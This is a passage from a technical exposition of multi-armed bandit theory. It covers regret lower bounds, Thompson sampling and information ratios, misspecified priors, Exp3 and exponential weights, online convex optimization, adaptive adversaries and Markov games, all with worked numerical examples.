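*Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a policy whose regret stays bounded however long the agent plays, provided the agent knows the mean of the best arm and a positive lower bound on the gap. With two levers, a simple rule achieves this. Suppose the bird knows that one lever pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability at most 0.5. It pulls a lever whose average payoff so far is at least 0.65, and when neither qualifies it pulls each once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a lever's average is on the wrong side of 0.65 after n pulls with probability at most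 e^{−0.045n}. Summed over n, these probabilities come to less than 22 for each lever, so the bird pulls the worse lever at most about 45 times on average. If that lever pays with probability 0.5, the regret never exceeds about 13.

The Lai–Robbins proof fails here because the altered bandit would need a lever that pays with probability above 0.8, and the class contains no such bandit. The logarithmic bound would still apply if the agent knew only the gap. For example, if the levers pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, raising the worse one to 0.8 makes it the best and leaves the gap at 0.3. If the agent knows only the best mean, the conference version, *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2013), shows that regret multiplied by the gap must still grow logarithmically in the worst case.

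Regret also depends on the kind of noise. Suppose every reward is either 0.25 above or 0.25 below the lever's mean, with equal probability. Once the agent has seen both values from a lever, it knows the mean exactly, and this takes three pulls on average. Regret is therefore at most three times the sum of the gaps, whatever T is. Lattimore and Szepesvári set a version of this as an exercise. The lower-bound proofs give no useful bound here because levers with different means have infinite KL divergence.

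The bound would also no longer hold if the bird could see what reward each lever would have given at every step, because it could then always choose the lever with the better average so far. For levers that give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, its regret would never exceed about 3.5.

Enlarging a class cannot lower its minimax regret if the benchmark and feedback stay the same. The class of all infra-bandits includes the ordinary ones, so the √(KT) lower bound also holds for it. But loosening a *single hypothesis* changes the benchmark. An infra-bandit that allows each lever any reward probability from 0.49 to 0.51 guarantees only 0.49 per step. Every policy earns at least that in expectation, so no policy has positive maximin regret, even though a law of this kind can contain the hard pair from the beginning of this section. Lower bounds for imprecise bandits therefore need pairs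 of laws with different guarantees.

### A checklist for lower-bound claims

1. Put the quantifiers in order. "For every policy there is a bad bandit" is true, while "there is a bandit that is bad for every policy" is false, because some policy always pulls that bandit's best arm. The same care applies to high-probability bounds. If the designer fixes the failure probability δ in advance, a policy can keep regret to the order of √(KT ln(K/δ)) for rewards in [0, 1]. But Lattimore and Szepesvári show that, on Gaussian bandits, no single policy achieves a multiple of √(KT)·√(ln(1/δ)) for all δ and T at once.

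2. Ask whether the policy may know the horizon. The √(KT) proof fixes T and then considers every policy, including those designed for that T. It therefore also limits agents that know their discount factor. By the earlier conversion from discounts to steps, some two-lever bandit forces a normalized discounted regret of at least about 0.069√(1 − γ). A lower bound that covers only policies ignorant of the horizon is weaker, as the earlier example of the bird that waits before settling showed.

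3. Check that the hard instances lie in the class. Both members of the pair must satisfy every assumption of the claim, including the range of rewards, the type of noise and anything the agent knows in advance. Normal rewards prove nothing about rewards in [0, 1] until someone repeats the argument with bounded ones.

Kosoy's thesis states the lower bound √(KN)/20 (after rescaling) for any policy and any positive number of steps N, with no condition on the number of arms K. The quantifiers are in the right order, the policy may know N, and the rewards take only the two extreme values, so they lie in the class. But the bound fails with one arm, where regret is always zero, and with 900 arms and a single step, where the bound would be 1.5 although regret after one step is at most 1. Requiring at least two arms, and at least as many steps as arms, avoids both problems.

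## Posterior sampling and the information ratio

A Bayes-optimal policy makes full use of a prior, which UCB ignores, but it is usually infeasible to compute because the agent must plan for every belief its future data might lead to. In 1933 William Thompson proposed a rule for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials. This rule, now called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling, takes much less computation. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior (the prior updated on the data so far) and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The agent therefore pulls each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is best.

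### One update with two levers

Suppose a bird can pull two levers and starts with independent uniform priors over each lever's chance of giving a seed. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the update rule. Each lever has a pair of counts that starts at (1, 1). A seed adds one to the lever's first count, and a miss adds one to its second. When the counts are (a, b), the posterior over the lever's chance x of giving a seed is a beta distribution, with density proportional to x^{a−1}(1 − x)^{b−1}.

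At first each lever is equally likely to be the better one. The bird steps on lever 1 and gets a seed, so lever 1 now has counts (2, 1) and density 2x. Lever 2 is still uniform, so it is worse than a lever of quality x with probability x. The probability that lever 1 is better is therefore the mean of lever 1's distribution, 2/3, and the bird picks lever 1 next with that probability. If it picks lever 2 instead and gets nothing, the probability that lever 1 is better rises to 5/6.

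Thompson sampling stops trying actions when there is nothing useful to learn from them. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two levers have given 600 and 400 rewards in 1,000 pulls each, and a third has given 2 rewards in 5 pulls. A greedy agent would keep pulling the first lever. Thompson sampling picks the first lever with a probability of about 0.82, the second with about 0, and the third with about 0.18.

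### Paying for information with regret

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the regret of this rule by comparing it with what the agent learns. If arm a is best with probability pₐ, the entropy of the best arm is the sum of −pₐ ln pₐ. It is zero when the agent is certain and ln K when all K arms are equally likely. The information ratio at step t is

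Γₜ = (expected regret at step t)² / (expected fall in entropy at step t),

with both expectations taken given the history. For the bird's first step, the better lever pays 2/3 on average and the bird earns 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/6. The entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.637, whichever way the pull turns out, and the ratio is about 0.49.

*If Γₜ never exceeds Γ, the Bayesian regret over T steps is at most √(ΓHT), where H is the entropy of the best arm under the prior.*

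1. By definition, the expected regret at step t is at most the square root of Γ times the expected fall in entropy.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these T square roots is at most √(ΓT) times the square root of the total expected fall.
3. The total fall cannot exceed H, because entropy is never negative.

*For Thompson sampling with K arms and rewards in [0, 1], Γ is at most K/2.*

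1. Given the history, the arm that the agent picks and the arm that is truly best are independent and have the same distribution. Let dₐ be the amount by which arm a's expected reward rises on learning that a is best. The expected regret is then the sum of pₐdₐ.
2. The information from pulling arm a is an average of KL divergences. For each arm b, with weight p_b, it compares the distribution of a's reward if b is best with its overall distribution. We keep only the term where b is a. By Pinsker's inequality, which also bounds differences between the means of rewards in [0, 1], that divergence is at least 2dₐ². Since the agent pulls a with probability pₐ, the expected information is at least the sum of 2pₐ²dₐ².
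3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of the sum of pₐdₐ is at most K times the sum of pₐ²dₐ², and so at most K/2 times the information.

Together these give a Bayesian regret of at most √(KHT/2). If each of 10 arms is equally likely to be best, H is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 339. If the prior gives one arm a 0.9 probability of being best and divides the rest equally among the others, H is 0.54 and the bound falls to 165. UCB's gap-free guarantee for the same problem is about 3,840, but it holds for every bandit individually rather than on average over the prior.

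The factor K/2 reflects the worst case, in which one arm's rewards give no information about the others. If the agent sees every arm's reward at each step, the same proof gives Γ ≤ 1/2 and the bound falls from 339 to 107. For a linear bandit with D dimensions, Russo and Van Roy prove Γ ≤ D/2. The algorithm is the same in each case, and running it doesn't require knowing Γ or H.

With infinitely many arms, H can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes Dong and Van Roy's remedy for rewards that vary continuously across actions, which is to replace the unknown parameter with a compressed version. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves a bound of 14√(KT) for any prior, with no entropy term. The constant is so large that √(KHT/2) is smaller unless there are more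 than about 10¹⁷⁰ arms. The earlier lower bound of order √(KT) on Bayesian regret shows that this rate cannot be improved in general.

All these bounds compare the agent with one that knows the best arm. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, instead compare Thompson sampling with the best possible learner. They prove a 2014 conjecture that Thompson sampling pulls suboptimal arms at most twice as often, in expectation, as any other policy. The result requires the arms to be independent under the prior.

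### Actions worth taking only for what they reveal

Without independence, Thompson sampling can do much worse than another algorithm. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which one of K levers always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra lever pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good lever, so one pull identifies the good lever. But the extra lever is never the best one, so Thompson sampling never pulls it. With K = 1,000, it tries the ordinary levers one after another and makes 499.5 mistakes on average. UCB has the same weakness.

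Information-directed sampling chooses the action probabilities that minimize the information ratio at each step. Here it pulls the extra lever first and has a total regret below 1. The proof of the √(ΓHT) bound doesn't depend on using Thompson sampling, so it also covers this rule, whose ratio is by construction never larger than Thompson sampling's. The decision-estimation coefficient trades off regret and information in a similar way, but in the worst case instead of under a prior.

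The rule sometimes has to randomize. Suppose lever 1 pays with probability 1/2, lever 2 pays with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and a deterministic agent chooses based only on its current belief about lever 2. If it ever picks lever 1, it learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks lever 1 forever. Otherwise, it always picks lever 2. In either case, its regret grows in proportion to T under some prior.

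Information-directed sampling requires extra computation because the agent must work out how much each action would reveal. It also looks only one step ahead, but its regret bound still holds.

### Markov decision processes

*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) extends the method to Markov decision processes with S states and A actions. The agent acts in episodes of τ steps, and the state resets at the start of each. In each episode, the agent draws one process from the posterior and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. The paper proves a Bayesian regret bound of order τS√(AT ln(SAT)) for any prior.

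Regret is hard to bound directly because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. But at the start of each episode, the true process and the sampled one have the same distribution given the history, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret in the episode is therefore the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled process and its value in the true one. This difference is a sum of one-step prediction errors at the states the agent visits. The errors shrink roughly like 1/√n after n visits to a state–action pair, and adding them up gives the √T rate.

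"(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling" tests the algorithm on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent earns a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right, but its attempts to move right often fail. Over 10,000 steps in 20-step episodes, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69, compared with 1,260 for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2. With the constants in the proof, the theoretical bound is over 300,000, far more than the largest possible regret of 10,000, so the theorem explains the rate of learning but not why regret was so low in this experiment.

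The resets limit the loss from any trap to one episode. Without resets, Thompson sampling with equal prior weights on the heaven-and-hell pair goes to hell half the time. The theory of universal agents covers how Thompson sampling behaves in general environments.

### Guarantees for one environment

An agent certain that lever 1 is best has H = 0, so its Bayesian regret is zero. If lever 2 is in fact better by 0.1, the agent's regret over 10,000 steps is 1,000. Bayesian regret excludes this loss because it averages over the agent's own prior, which gives no weight to environments where lever 2 is better. Statisticians call a guarantee about regret in a fixed environment frequentist.

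Dividing the Bayesian regret by the true hypothesis's prior weight gives a frequentist bound, but the bound is often too large to be useful. For the ten-armed example and a weight of 0.01, it is 33,900. Osband and colleagues use this argument to conclude that regret grows at nearly the √T rate as long as the true process is "not impossible under the prior". This is correct if the true process itself has positive prior weight, but it may fail for an individual process under a continuous prior.

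*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) works out the dependence on the prior exactly for two arms and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small prior weight p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p). In the paper's hard example, lever 2 pays with probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, while lever 1 pays with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true hypothesis and 1/2 − Δ under the other. With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the paper's Δ is 0.035. While the agent's belief in the true hypothesis stays near 0.01, it tries lever 1 about once in 100 steps, or about 100 times in 10,000 steps. Those 100 pulls give a total KL divergence between the hypotheses of only about 1, so most of the agent's lifetime may pass before it notices its error.

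For some fixed, uninformative priors, Thompson sampling has frequentist guarantees comparable to UCB's. For example, Russo and Van Roy cite a regret bound of order √(KT ln T) that holds for every bandit with binary rewards when the agent uses independent uniform priors. Such priors ensure that the agent explores each arm enough.

### When the prior is wrong

Small errors in a prior do little harm over a small number of steps, T. Let ε be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the correct one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the wrong prior reduces Thompson sampling's expected total reward by at most 2T²ε. Roughly, an agent with the wrong prior acts differently from one with the right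 prior with probability at most 2ε per step, or 2Tε over all T steps, and a divergence reduces total reward by at most T. For ε = 0.001 the bound is 20 over 100 steps, but it is vacuous from 500 steps on. For the worst priors, the quadratic dependence on T is unavoidable.

Recent work separates regret that the agent incurs once from regret that keeps accumulating. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) finds that a correct but very wide prior adds one-time regret. In its bound, doubling the prior's width in every direction doubles the initial exploration term and leaves the √T term unchanged, up to logarithmic factors.

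A prior that confidently favors the wrong option can increase regret. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) considers choosing among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug when the prior puts probability 0.8 on a wrong dose. With a gap of 0.2 between doses, it shows that identifying the right dose with 99% confidence can require a regret of at least 6.0, or about 30 treatments at an inferior dose. The same formula gives 4.0 for a uniform prior, so most of that regret comes from requiring 99% confidence. The bound grows only logarithmically as the prior becomes more confident. However, it is a lower bound, and the √(T/p) result shows that Thompson sampling can incur far more regret.

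*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) uses a learned model of sequences, and its bound on regret per step includes a term for the model's imperfection that stays constant as T grows. The paper points out that earlier frequentist bounds avoided such a term by assuming diffuse priors, which suggests that the term is not just the result of a loose analysis. The √(T/p) rate supports this reading, because regret can be of order T if p can be as small as 1/T.

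### When no hypothesis is true

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two arms, two hypotheses and normally distributed rewards when both hypotheses are false. Suppose the arms' true means are 0.5 and 0.3.

Suppose the true means of the two arms are 0.5 and 0.3. One hypothesis predicts 0.9 and 0.3, and the other predicts 0.5 and 0.7, so each overestimates the arm it ranks higher and is right about the other arm. Whenever the agent favours one hypothesis, it mostly pulls the arm which that hypothesis overestimates, and the rewards count as evidence against the hypothesis. The agent's beliefs therefore oscillate forever. Because the two errors are equally large, it pulls each arm half the time in the long run, and since the second arm is worse by 0.2, its average regret is 0.1 per step.

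Now suppose one hypothesis predicts 0.5 and 0.1 for the two arms, and the other predicts 0.1 and 0.3. Each is correct about the arm it recommends and too low for the other arm. When one hypothesis becomes more probable, the agent plays its arm more often, and the rewards tend to make that hypothesis more probable still. The agent eventually settles on one of them, partly by luck. If it settles on the second, it loses 0.2 per step from then on.

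Some false pairs are harmless. If one hypothesis is closer to the truth on both arms, the agent's beliefs converge to it, and regret per step vanishes if that hypothesis recommends the better arm. Dai and colleagues expect that as the number of hypotheses grows, beliefs will oscillate among all of them less often and will instead settle on one or a few.

### From hypotheses to laws

Laws are meant for worlds that no exact hypothesis describes, so sampling from a posterior over laws would be useful. But Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each observation, and a law under which a lever may pay with any probability from 0.35 to 0.65 does not give a single likelihood. The regret proofs also assume that the true hypothesis and the sampled one have the same distribution, but there may be no single true law.

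Liu and Li use the missing likelihood to prove that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight is a martingale. Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.75, the only rival hypothesis says 0.25, and each hypothesis has weight 1/2. A reward raises the true hypothesis's weight to 3/4 and a miss lowers it to 1/4, so the expected reciprocal is 0.75 × 4/3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, its initial value. By the maximal inequality, the probability that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The proof works because the likelihood in Bayes' rule is also the probability with which the world produces the data, so the two cancel in the expectation.

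Choosing one representative probability for each law does not restore this protection. Suppose the 0.35-to-0.65 law has two rivals, one under which the lever pays with probability 0.3 and one under which it pays with probability 0.7. If the real probability is 0.35, the law's representative must be below about 0.4 to predict better than 0.3 does. If the real probability is 0.65, the representative must be above about 0.6 to predict better than 0.7 does. No single number meets both conditions, so enough data can make the agent discard a true law.

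Averaging the likelihood over the whole interval solves this problem, but Murphy can still imitate a sharper, false hypothesis for a long time and then stop. The martingale no longer limits how far the true law's weight falls during the imitation.

The agent can still use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to test a law against a lever's average reward, whatever Murphy does. These tests give the agent a set of laws that the data have not ruled out, but not the posterior probabilities that the information-ratio argument requires.

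## Adversarial bandits and online convex optimization

Posterior sampling requires a probability for every observation, and UCB's guarantee requires each lever's mean reward to stay fixed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that in applications such as advertising and routing, rewards may drift over time or depend on an adversary. The adversarial bandit setting makes no assumptions about how rewards are generated. In each round, each of K levers has a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent picks a lever without knowing the losses.

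### Why the agent must randomize

Suppose the bird follows a deterministic policy for choosing between two levers. An adversary who knows the policy can predict every move, and can assign a loss of 1 to the lever the bird is about to pull and 0 to the other. The bird's total loss over T rounds is then T. The two levers' losses add up to 1 in each round, so one of the levers has a total loss of at most T/2, and the bird's regret against that lever is at least T/2. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) extends this construction to any number of levers. The construction works against UCB because UCB is deterministic. An agent that randomizes can do better, because an adversary who knows its policy still can't predict its random choices.

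The benchmark also has to change, since the levers may not have fixed means. The usual benchmark for adversarial bandits is the best fixed lever in hindsight. The best *sequence* of levers is too strict a benchmark. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two levers pays in each of 10,000 rounds. The best sequence wins every round, while every policy wins half of them on average, so regret against the best sequence is 5,000. The lever that turns out better in hindsight wins only about 5,040 rounds on average, so regret against it is about 40.

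### Exponential weights

Suppose for now that the agent sees every lever's loss after each round (full information). Let Lᵢ be lever i's total loss so far. The exponential-weights algorithm gives lever i the weight e^{−ηLᵢ}, where η > 0 is a learning rate, and pulls each lever with probability proportional to its weight. Each round therefore multiplies a lever's weight by e^{−ηℓ}, where ℓ is its loss in that round. This update looks like Bayes' rule with e^{−ηℓ} in place of the likelihood, but it requires no hypothesis about how the losses arise.

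*For any losses in [0, 1], the expected regret against the best fixed lever is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8.*

1. Let W be the sum of the weights. It starts at K.
2. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^{−ηℓᵢ} under the agent's probabilities. Let a be the average loss under the same probabilities. Step 3 of the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, which also works for negative λ, shows that the factor is at most e^{−ηa + η²/8}.
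3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most K·e^{−ηA + η²T/8}, where A is the agent's total expected loss.
4. W is also at least the weight of the best lever, e^{−ηL*}, where L* is that lever's total loss. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives A − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The best learning rate is η = √(8 ln K/T), which gives a regret bound of √(T ln K/2). For 10 levers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107. For two levers the bound is 59, and every policy has a regret of about 40 against the fair coin, so the bound can't be improved much.

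### Exp3

A bandit agent sees only the loss of the lever it pulled, but it can still estimate the losses of the others. If it pulls lever i with probability pᵢ, it estimates that lever's loss as ℓᵢ/pᵢ when it pulls the lever and as 0 when it doesn't. For example, a lever with a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss. Exp3 runs the exponential-weights algorithm on these importance-weighted estimates. Peter Auer and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and Slivkins notes that it needs little computation per round.

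The estimates can be much larger than 1, so the bound in step 2 no longer applies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof uses the inequality e^{−x} ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 instead, which replaces η²/8 with η²/2 times the average squared estimate. When the agent pulls lever i, that average is pᵢ(ℓᵢ/pᵢ)², which is at most 1/pᵢ. The agent pulls lever i with probability pᵢ, so the expected value of this bound is K. The expected regret is therefore at most

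(ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

If the agent knows T, the best learning rate gives a regret bound of √(2KT ln K), or about 679 for 10 levers and 10,000 rounds. If it doesn't know T, it can use the rate √(ln K/(Kt)) in round t, and the bound becomes 2√(KT ln K), or about 960. This bound holds at every T, so the earlier conversion to discounted regret applies. With 10 levers and γ = 0.9999, the normalized discounted regret against the best fixed lever is at most about 0.085.

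Ordinary bandits are a special case of adversarial ones, so the √(KT) lower bound still applies, and Exp3 is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the √(KT)/20 bound in a setting that includes the two conditions Kosoy's statement omits.

Exp3's guarantee of 960 is a quarter of UCB's gap-free guarantee for the same number of levers and rounds, and it holds under much weaker assumptions. UCB has the better guarantee on easy bandits. If one of ten levers is better than the rest by 0.5, UCB's gap-dependent bound after a million rounds is about 1,010, while Exp3's is about 9,600.

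These bounds apply to regret averaged over the agent's random choices. A single run of Exp3 can have much higher regret, because an estimate's variance can be as large as 1/pᵢ. The variant Exp3.P biases the estimates in favour of rarely pulled levers and mixes in some uniform exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)). For 10 levers, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 4,280.

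### Online convex optimization

In online convex optimization, the agent picks a point xₜ from a convex set in each round and then sees a convex loss function fₜ. Suppose the bird chooses a position x on a perch of length 1, a seed lands at z, and the loss is the distance |x − z|. Online gradient descent moves the bird a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss:

xₜ₊₁ = the point of the set nearest to xₜ − ηgₜ,

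where gₜ is the gradient of fₜ at xₜ. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the set and G the largest possible length of a gradient. *The regret against any fixed point x\* is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.*

1. A convex function lies above its tangents, so fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x\*) is at most gₜ·(xₜ − x\*). It is therefore enough to bound the sum of these inner products.
2. Before the agent returns to the set, its squared distance from x\* is |xₜ − x\*|² − 2ηgₜ·(xₜ − x\*) + η²|gₜ|². Moving to the nearest point of a convex set can't increase the distance to a point inside it, so |xₜ₊₁ − x\*|² is no larger.
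3. Rearranging, gₜ·(xₜ − x\*) is at most (|xₜ − x\*|² − |xₜ₊₁ − x\*|²)/(2η) + ηG²/2. When we add up the rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves the result.

With η = D/(G√T), the bound is DG√T, so the bird's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), which credits the online version of the algorithm to Zinkevich, uses steps that shrink over time, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance. The bound is then 1.5·DG√T.

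This algorithm is deterministic, so its protection from the adversary must come from convexity. Suppose the loss is instead 1 within 0.1 of a spot the adversary chooses and 0 elsewhere on the perch. The adversary can predict the bird's position and choose that spot, so the bird loses every round. But the loss is 1 on at most a fifth of the perch in each round, so some fixed position loses in at most a fifth of the rounds, and the bird's regret is at least 0.8T.

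If the agent chooses a probability for each lever, its expected loss is linear in those probabilities, so the problem is convex. Gradient descent works here, but its regret bound grows like √(KT) even with full information, because a vector of K losses can have length √K. Mirror descent can avoid this by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap at one point between a convex function h and its tangent at another point. *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods* (2017) proves mirror descent's regret bound by the same cancellation as in step 3. If h is half the squared length, mirror descent is gradient descent. If h is the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ, the divergence is KL divergence and the algorithm is exponential weights. For 1,000 levers and 10,000 rounds, the general bounds are about 4,470 for gradient descent and 372 for exponential weights.

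*On the Universality of Online Mirror Descent* (2011) proves that, for a general class of convex online problems, mirror descent with the right h achieves a nearly optimal regret rate whenever some algorithm can learn the problem, but finding that h is a separate task.

### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses in advance, while an adaptive adversary can choose each round's losses after seeing the agent's earlier actions. Exp3's bound on expected regret against each fixed lever still holds in the adaptive case. But hindsight regret uses the losses from the actual history, and the adversary might have chosen different losses if the agent had used that lever throughout.

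Suppose that after each use of lever 1 the feeder jams for one round, during which both levers have a loss of 1. When the feeder isn't jammed, lever 1 has a loss of 0 and lever 2 a loss of 0.2. A bird that always uses lever 1 has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, yet it has no hindsight regret, because lever 2 was just as bad in each of those rounds. A bird that always uses lever 2 has a loss of only 0.2 per round, but its hindsight regret is also 0.2 per round, because lever 1 would have had a loss of 0 each time.

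Every agent with vanishing hindsight regret per round, including Exp3, does badly here. Such an agent must nearly always use lever 1 when the feeder works, and each use causes a jam. The feeder is therefore jammed at least about half the time, and the agent loses at least about 0.5 per round.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost had it used a fixed action from the start and the adversary had reacted to that action. In the jamming feeder example, always using lever 1 has a policy regret of about 0.8 per round, and always using lever 2 has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low hindsight regret, and the feeder shows that in general it does not. Hindsight regret against a reacting opponent is still useful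 in game theory, because the definition of an equilibrium also compares each player's action with alternatives while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that looks only at the agent's first action and sets every later loss to 1 if the agent chose a particular action and to 0 otherwise. This is the heaven-and-hell problem again, so policy regret can grow in proportion to T while hindsight regret is zero.

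The result changes if the adversary has bounded memory, so that losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The agent can then repeat each action for a block of τ rounds and give Exp3 the block's average loss. Only the first m losses in a block depend on actions from earlier blocks, which adds at most m to the regret for each of the T/τ blocks. Exp3 makes one decision per block, and each decision lasts τ rounds, so its own regret is of order √(Tτ). The two terms balance when τ is about T^{1/3}, which gives policy regret of order T^{2/3}. On the jamming feeder, a long block of lever 1 has an average loss near 1 and a long block of lever 2 has one near 0.2, so Exp3 learns to prefer lever 2. Bounded memory plays the same role here as assuming there are no traps, because a mistake stops affecting the losses after m rounds.

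### Worst-case regret as Bayesian regret

Adversarial bounds don't use a prior, but a minimax theorem connects them to Bayesian ones. Suppose an opponent hides a seed under one of two cups and the bird picks a cup. If the bird announces its probabilities first, it can guarantee a half chance of a seed by tossing a coin. If the opponent announces first, it can limit the bird to a half chance by tossing a coin to choose where to hide the seed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this to show that, under suitable conditions, it doesn't matter who announces first when both sides can randomize.

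*A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) applies the minimax theorem to each round of a T-round game, working backwards from the last. Each application reverses the order of play, so the adversary first announces a distribution for the round's loss given the past, and the agent then minimizes its expected loss. Together, these distributions define a distribution over whole sequences of losses, which is a prior. With full information, this agent is Bayes-optimal because its actions don't affect what it sees. So *the minimax regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior*, with both measured against the best fixed action in hindsight.

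The theorem requires the agent's choices to form a compact convex set and the adversary's to form a compact set. The loss must be bounded, continuous and convex in the agent's choice, although convexity is unnecessary if the agent may randomize. The agent must also see the adversary's choice after each round. If the loss is not convex and the agent cannot randomize, the equality can fail by a wide margin. For example, a deterministic agent with two levers has a worst-case regret of at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, but its Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior is at most 59.

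The equality can give upper bounds without an algorithm, because it is enough to bound the Bayesian regret for every prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári extended the approach to bandit feedback in their work on partial monitoring and obtained the bound √(2KT) mentioned earlier. For 10 levers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 447, compared with 679 for Exp3.

A Bayes-optimal policy for the least favourable prior need not perform well in the worst case. Under the fair-coin prior, whose Bayesian regret of 40 is close to the largest possible, every policy is Bayes-optimal, including one that always pulls lever 1. If lever 2 pays every time and lever 1 never does, that policy has a regret of T. The equality also concerns only the least favourable prior, which may be far from a designer's own.

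### Hindsight regret in Markov games

In a Markov game, an agent and an opponent act at the same time, and the next state and the reward depend on both actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study an agent that plays T episodes of H steps each and never sees the opponent's actions. They prove that for any algorithm, some game with at most two states and two agent actions per step forces a regret of order

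min(√(2^H·T), T)

against the best fixed policy in hindsight. A policy here is a rule for a whole episode.

The hard game works like a combination lock. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and in every episode the opponent randomly chooses which is good and which is bad. To stay on the good path, the agent must copy or reverse each state's label according to a secret H-bit code. After one mistake, it stays on the bad path until the episode ends. The labels look equally random on both paths, so the agent can learn only from the reward at the end, which is slightly more likely on the good path. The agent therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one for each code. With H = 30, regret can grow linearly in T for about a billion episodes, even though one fixed policy does well in every episode.

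This opponent doesn't react to anything the agent did in earlier episodes, so policy regret would be just as large. Regret is large here because the right policy takes too long to find, but it can also be large when there is nothing to learn. In an example from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the opponent plays H random bits in each episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its last bit matches the opponent's. Every agent wins half the time on average. But when H is large, hardly any two episodes begin with the same H − 1 bits, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use those bits to pick the matching last bit in nearly every episode. Regret against such policies is at least T/4 until T reaches 2^{H−2}.

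Tian and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the minimax value of the game, the most the agent can guarantee against any opponent. They give an efficient algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows like T^{2/3}. Appel and Kosoy cite the exponential lower bound as a reason to use maximin regret. They use an estimator that imitates a prediction market to prove a bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

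The lower bound is a good reason to give up hindsight regret when hypotheses leave the transitions between states open, as laws often do. But Tian and colleagues point out that algorithms with hindsight regret of order √T exist when the transitions are fixed and only the rewards vary. The lower bound also does not show that the maximin value is the most demanding benchmark an agent can meet.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, use a more demanding benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent, in each state, may use only the action probabilities it used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the reward of the best response to it, as in ordinary hindsight regret. If the opponent varies, the benchmark is at least the minimax value. They prove a regret bound of order H^{3/2}S√(AT),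 up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent, using a version of mirror descent that tracks exponentially many candidate value tables. Whether an efficient algorithm can match this rate is an open question.

Part of the difficulty is that efficient methods estimate the value of later states from past averages, which lag when the opponent changes. Suppose a state has a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then 1 for the next 10,000. The running average never exceeds 0.01, so the estimated losses over those last 10,000 episodes add up to about 50, while the true total is 10,000. Giving recent data more weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that this trade-off forces a regret of order T^{2/3} for one such algorithm.

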